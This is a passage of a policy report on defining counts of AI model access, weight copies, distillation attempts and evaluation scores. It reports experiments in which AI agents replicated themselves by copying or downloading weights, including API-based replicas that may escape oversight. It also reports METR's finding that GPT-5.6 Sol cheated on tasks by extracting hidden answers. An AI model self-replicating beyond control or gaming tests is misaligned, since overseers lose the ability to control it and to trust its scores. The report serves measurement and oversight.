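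In later rounds, the researchers tested whether working copies of Qwen3.5-122B could make further copies. Excluding refusals, the copies succeeded in 9 percent of runs in the second round and 6 percent in the third. The target machines differed between rounds, so the lower rates do not show that the copies were less capable. All the targets were simple systems built for the experiment, without the defences of a real company's servers, so the rates are not estimates of success against such servers.

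### Direct copies and public downloads

In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from the machine that held them. In a smaller share, it worked out, without any suggestion, that the model was public and downloaded the weights from Hugging Face. Opus 4.6 did this most often. Air and colleagues count both methods as successful replication and do not say how many runs used each.

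An AI system can set up a model on a second machine by copying the weights there directly or by downloading them from Hugging Face. A count of working agents would treat these the same, because either way the second machine ends up with a model that runs without help from the first. The difference matters when counting how weights spread, because only the download can appear in Hugging Face's figures, where it can raise the total by one and looks like any other user's download.

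Direct copying is also more relevant than downloading to the theft of closed models. It shows that an agent can move about 119 gigabytes of weights from one machine to another, which is part of what such a theft would require, while downloading shows only that the agent can install a public model. If ten of Opus 4.6's 29 successes were downloads, for example, its success rate by direct copying would be 19 out of 36, or 53 percent.

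Even a direct copy in this experiment is limited evidence, because the researchers had left the weights where the agent could read them. A developer of a closed model would try to prevent that.

### Cases the definitions leave open

The count of weight files, a tracked measure, can be higher or lower than the count of working agents, a functional measure.

| Case | New weight files | New working agents | Do the counts agree? |
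| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights copied but never run | 1 | 0 | No |
| Compressed copy with lower ability | 1 | 1 or 0, depending on the ability required | Only if the copy is good enough |
| Agent restarted elsewhere, still calling the original model through an API | 0 | 1 | No |

The tests at Fudan and at Palisade, the organisation behind the May 2026 study, count copied weights as a failure if they never run. But neither test continues after the trial, and somebody could start the model a month later. The number of working agents would then rise without any new transfer of weights. For a closed model, the EU Code would require a report of the copied file even if nobody ever ran it.

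A compressed copy is harder to classify. An agent might quantize its weights, as repackagers on Hugging Face do, and produce a less capable copy. The definition by Pan and colleagues requires a copy to have the same functionality, but the weaker copy would pass their greeting test. Suppose the original solves 70 of 100 programming tasks and the compressed copy solves 50. If a working agent has to solve at least 40, the copy counts as one new file and one new working agent. If it has to solve at least 60, the copy counts only as a new file. A file count could also miss the copy if it included only exact duplicates of the original weights.

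The two Shanghai groups disagree about whether an agent that restarts elsewhere but keeps using an API counts as a replica. Zhang and colleagues count such agents because each one uses network capacity, adds to what operators have to monitor and may escape oversight. In their view, 20 API-based replicas pose a risk to the system comparable to 20 replicas with local weights. Pan and colleagues exclude them because they all depend on a server that the developer can switch off.

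For someone running a cluster, Zhang and colleagues have the better argument, since 20 unwanted agents can disrupt other services wherever the model is hosted. Their argument is weaker on loss of control, because if the agents share an API account, the developer can stop them all by closing it, while someone would have to find and stop each local copy separately. But the developer must first notice the extra requests, and a search for copied weights would find nothing.

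## How access, copying and evaluation figures should be defined

A company that publishes a count of users, copies or extraction attempts should state what it counts as one user, copy or attempt, where it looked and how many it probably missed. Published reporting standards for AI developers list the facts to report, mostly about internal use, but largely leave developers to define the numbers.

### One report for three legal regimes

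Delaney and colleagues wrote their reporting standard for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A developer can use it to write a single report on internal use for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice.

The report covers two threats. A model might do harm on its own initiative, or an employee or contractor might misuse, steal or tamper with one. For each, the developer gives evidence about whether the model or person has the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm.

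The evidence on opportunity includes approximate numbers of employees and contractors at each level of access, such as using the model through an API, fine-tuning it or holding its weights. The weights of retired models count too if the models are still highly capable. The developer also reports how many people can use versions with reduced safety filters. If one AI system monitors others, the developer reports the share of known bad behaviour the monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms.

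| What the developer reports | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why internal use is safe enough | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Detailed justification for accepting the risks |
| What the models do | Left to the developer | Past and expected use, including in developing other models |
| Security measures | General approach to reducing risk | All security measures, including those against insiders |
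| Number of people at each level of access | Left to the developer | Left to the developer |

A developer following the standard reports at least every three months, and within 14 days if something undermines its argument that internal use is safe. Full reports cover only systems that pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released. SB 53 instead uses a training compute threshold, so Delaney and colleagues recommend at least a brief report on any model above it. A developer that leaves out a category of evidence should explain why, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the omission was deliberate.

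Access counts under this standard would still be hard to add up because it has no rule for counting people with several kinds of access. Suppose a developer reports 3,000 people with API access, 300 who can fine-tune the model and 40 who hold the weights. The total is 3,000 if everyone in the two smaller groups also has API access, but 3,340 if the groups don't overlap. The public probably wouldn't see these counts, since developers would send them to regulators in a confidential annex with the other material on insiders.

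### Other proposals on use and deployment

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. They reject definitions limited to models available "exclusively" inside the company, because these leave out public models that do sensitive work there. Their own definition leaves out an unreleased model that staff use only to draft emails.

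One proposal is for developers to publish disclosures on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly. One of these disclosures is the share of internal computing that goes to models doing privileged tasks, averaged over the month before publication. The period is clear, but developers can choose whether to measure computing in operations, processor hours or tokens. If these models process 20 percent of a company's internal tokens but need ten times as many operations per token as its other models, their share is 20 percent in tokens and 71 percent in operations.

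Charnock and colleagues also considered asking for the number of internal deployments and how long each had been running, but gave these lower priority than which tasks the models do, how autonomously they work and how the company monitors them. That is sensible for judging risk, but a developer could follow their proposal without revealing how many unreleased models it has in use.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how many AI researchers a company has, how it divides its computing power between activities and how much of its research budget it spends on computing. For AI products in public use, Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* recommends sharing usage by place, industry and purpose, along with total chat time and information on downstream applications. These figures would be useful, but each would still need a definition.

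### Seven statements to accompany a figure

The following list is a proposal made here, not an established standard. Anyone who publishes a count of access or copying should state:

- the unit, such as a named person, an account, a request or a file
- the channels included and excluded, with reasons for the exclusions
- the point of observation, meaning whose records the count comes from
- the period, and whether the figure is a running total or a snapshot
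- how the publisher removed duplicates, and which kinds remain
- the estimated detection rate, and how the publisher estimated it
- whether the figure is probably too high or too low, and for what purpose

When developers count the tokens used for distillation, they should report input and output separately, because a competitor trains mainly on the answers. A million tokens of long questions with one-word replies would provide much less training material than a million tokens of worked solutions. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for corporate reporting, also recommends separate figures for input and output tokens, because producing a token takes more energy than reading one.

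The counting period matters even when two companies use the same unit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) presents an index of AI use that includes monthly active users for Google's Gemini and weekly active users for ChatGPT. Suppose 100 people each use a model once every four weeks, spread evenly over the month. The model has 100 monthly users but 25 weekly users. An index can still track growth in each series, but these user counts are not a sound basis for ranking the two products.

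A good account of exclusions can be short. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of businesses using ChatGPT, matched 534 listed American companies to usage records, then dropped 117. The researchers explain in a footnote that 50 had no financial year in the data and 67 started using ChatGPT only after their last available financial year, so readers can see that the study leaves out some recent adopters.

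A publisher can sometimes remove duplicates using records it already has, such as the request logs that Hugging Face sells to some organisations. When it can't, it should say which duplicates remain.

Whether a figure is likely to be too high or too low depends on how readers use it. A count of approved accounts may be right for billing but too low as an estimate of how many people can use a model. A figure can also contain errors in both directions, as Lambert and Brand acknowledge for downloads. Calling such a figure "uncertain" gives readers very little information, so the publisher should describe each error separately.

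Definitions will sometimes have to change. A transparency proposal by Anthropic would require companies to keep old versions of their safety frameworks for at least five years. Organisations that publish counts could do the same with their definitions, and report figures for one period under both the old and the new definition so that readers can tell a change in behaviour from a change in counting.

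### Estimating what two detectors missed

The detection rate is the hardest of the seven statements to supply, because a company can't directly count what it failed to notice. Biologists have the same difficulty with wildlife, and they estimate populations with a method called capture-recapture. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second sample. If few animals in the second sample have tags, the population is probably large.

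A developer could treat two detectors as the two catches, one for extraction patterns in requests and one for suspicious payments. Both would cover the same accounts in the same month. In an invented example, the first flags 6,000 accounts and the second flags 5,000, with 3,000 flagged by both. Together they flag 6,000 + 5,000 − 3,000 = 8,000 different accounts.

The first detector caught 3,000 of the 5,000 accounts found by the second, or 60 percent. If it also caught 60 percent of all the accounts used for extraction, its 6,000 accounts imply a total of 10,000. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the general formula, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

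estimated total = first count × second count ÷ number on both lists

= 6,000 × 5,000 ÷ 3,000 = 10,000.

About 2,000 accounts therefore escaped both detectors, and the two together have a detection rate of 80 percent. To repeat the calculation, outsiders need the number of accounts found only by the first detector (3,000), only by the second (2,000) and by both (3,000). They cannot repeat it if the developer publishes only the combined total of 8,000.

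The method assumes that an account caught by one detector is no more or less likely to be caught by the other. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) warns that this is often doubtful in practice. Both detectors may catch the same easy cases, such as someone who sends thousands of near-identical prompts and pays with a stolen card, and miss a careful distiller.

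Suppose there are 10,000 accounts and the detectors still flag 6,000 and 5,000, but the overlap rises to 4,000 because both detect the easy cases more reliably. Together they have found 7,000 different accounts, and the formula estimates a total of 6,000 × 5,000 ÷ 4,000 = 7,500. The developer would conclude that it had missed 500 accounts when it had missed 3,000.

The error could also be much larger with the original counts of 6,000, 5,000 and 3,000. If there were another 10,000 accounts that neither detector could ever catch, those counts and the estimate of 10,000 would stay the same, but the true total would be 20,000. The developer couldn't detect this error from the two lists alone, so it should present its estimate as a probable minimum if the detectors look for similar signs.

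Other problems make the estimate too high. If one detector mainly catches direct customers and the other mainly catches cloud platform users, they will flag few of the same accounts even if each works well. With an overlap of only 1,000, the formula would give 30,000. The estimate also rises if an account appears on both lists but is not recognised as the same one. Innocent accounts flagged by mistake can raise it too. If 1,000 of the accounts flagged only by the first detector were mistakes, the corrected estimate would be 5,000 × 5,000 ÷ 3,000, or about 8,300.

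One remedy is to replace the second detector with a random sample. Suppose investigators carefully examine 20,000 accounts chosen at random from a service's 10 million and find 20 that distillers use. The first detector had flagged 12 of those 20, which again suggests a detection rate of 60 percent and a total of 10,000. Accounts that are easy to detect no longer distort the result, provided the investigators can recognise the ones that are hard to detect. But an estimate based on 20 distiller accounts is rough, and the work is expensive. Neither version can find distillers who buy conversation logs, because they need no account.

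*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) combines overlapping records from several reporting systems to estimate incidents that none of them recorded. Thefts of model weights are probably too rare for this method. If two detectors each find one theft and the thefts are different, the estimate requires dividing by the number of thefts both found, which is zero.

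*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) grades estimates by the evidence behind them, with the top grade for numbers read directly from an authoritative source. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or experts can't agree, it gives no number and calls this "principled abstention". Publishers should apply the same rule to undetected thefts of weights, since giving no estimate would be more honest than reporting zero.

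### What an evaluation score should specify

Evaluation results need similar definitions, because people use them to judge what someone with access to a model can do. This report also proposes that a published score specify which version the testers used, which safeguards were active, which tools the model had and what counted as success.

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human would need to do a task that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

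GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended heavily on how METR scored cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
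| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This may make the estimate too low, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success probably makes the estimate too high for ordinary work, where there is no finished answer for the model to find. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

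METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research tasks. A journalist who quoted only the 11.3-hour estimate or only the 270-hour one would give readers a precise number that METR doesn't trust.

Evaluation figures should state which version of the model was tested as well as how it was scored. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version, a name that suggests fewer safeguards. METR doesn't specify in its summary which version produced the estimates. A test without safeguards is useful for judging what a thief could do with stolen weights, but it may overstate what an ordinary customer can do. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so testers should publish those too where they can.

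### A model disclosure

Suppose an invented company releases Larch, an AI model with strong hacking skills, to selected security teams. Its disclosure could look like this:

| Item | Larch, 30 June 2027 |
| --- | --- |
| Tracked figure | 3,000 approved users |
| Unit | A named person with a valid login or key for the version with full cyber capabilities |
| Channels included | The company's API and two cloud platforms |
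| Channels excluded | 500 staff and contractors, listed separately; customers who receive only finished reports, because they can't instruct the model |
| Point of observation | User registers kept by the company and the two platforms |
| Period | Snapshot at the end of the day |
| Duplicates | Matched by work email; up to 100 people may appear twice |
| Detection rate | Nearly all approved users; 25% of unauthorised users, from a test in which monitoring spotted 10 of 40 deliberately shared logins |
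| Likely error | Too low for the number of people able to use the capability |
| Unauthorised users | 10 found so far; possibly as many as 200 |
| Functional range | 3,400 to 3,700 people |
| No estimate | Users of any stolen copy that the company hasn't noticed |

The lower end of the range is 3,410, which is the 3,000 approved users minus the 100 possible duplicates, plus the 500 staff and contractors and the 10 known intruders. The upper end is 3,700, which assumes no duplicates and 200 intruders. At the detection rate in the test, 10 known intruders would imply 40 in total, but the company allows for 200 in case real intruders are five times harder to spot than its own testers.

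The functional range is narrow only because approved users make up most of it. The number of unauthorised users could be anywhere from 10 to 200, and it has its own line because it matters more for a restricted release.

### Cost, secrets and security

Investors in small AI companies object to the cost of disclosure. In *AI Model Facts*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault argues that many proposed mandates do little for users and risk overwhelming startups with compliance work. His firm would benefit from lighter rules for startups, but the concern is reasonable. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of internal-use reports to come from setting up the process, though they did not analyse staff time or other costs.

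Six of the seven statements should take little work, because they mostly describe choices the publisher has already made. Estimating the detection rate would take much more. If examining an account takes ten minutes, the random sample of 20,000 accounts would take about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of one person's work. A large developer can do that work, but a startup should be able to write "not estimated" without penalty.

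Trade secrets are a harder problem because the same fact can matter to a competitor and to someone judging risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

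Companies could apply OpenAI's rule to their own figures by marking every item they withhold. METR did something similar for GPT-5.6 Sol by explaining that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, although METR changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review. Readers can use such disclosures to decide how much weight to give the result.

Companies can also publish part of the information. *How Organizations Use AI* used a random sample to limit what it revealed about OpenAI's business, and it measured use per employee. Such ratios show how intensively companies use a product, but not how many people use it in total. A company could publish the total as a broad range, such as 2,000 to 5,000 users, and send the exact figure to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies can give sensitive details to regulators first and publish them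 after a short delay.

Publishing detection rates could help attackers. Suppose a developer detects 60 percent of 1,000 extraction attempts through direct accounts but only 20 percent of 500 attempts through resellers. If it published both rates, distillers would learn that attempts through resellers are less likely to be detected. The developer could instead publish the combined rate of 47 percent and report the separate rates confidentially. Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend a confidential annex on insider threats, because a malicious employee could exploit details of how the company controls and monitors access.

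Secrecy protects less when attackers already know the weakness. Distillers who have used resellers for a year without losing an account know that using resellers works, even without a published detection rate. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for specific signals, such as the payment pattern that triggers a review, because a distiller who learned them could avoid them at once.

### When a count becomes a target

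Companies may change their behaviour to improve a number once outsiders start judging them by it. A developer praised for reporting few extraction attempts has a reason to search for them less thoroughly. If regulators reward a high detection rate, the developer can raise it by counting only the cases that are easy to detect. A limit on named users may push customers to share logins, which would lower the number of named users even as more people used the model.

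*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but that neither has proposed a level at which the figures would trigger limits. Without such a level, the companies have less reason to distort the figures, but publishing them doesn't commit the companies to anything.

Companies can also distort the figures behind legal thresholds. A rule based on what a system does can track risk closely, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that regulators can't easily verify what companies report about the system. If a rule is based on test results, companies could train models to pass the tests.

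Publishing related figures together would expose some of this distortion. A fall in detected extraction attempts is more convincing if the developer also reports that it examined as many accounts as before and that its detection rate held steady. If it examined half as many, readers can discount the fall. Regulators should also avoid penalising a company just for finding more cases.

Outside checks are still necessary because a company could misreport any of these figures. Charnock and colleagues mention a step toward such checks, a joint risk assessment published in May 2026 for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. For counts of users or extraction attempts, an auditor could draw its own random sample of accounts, which would prevent the company from choosing the cases used to calculate its detection rate.
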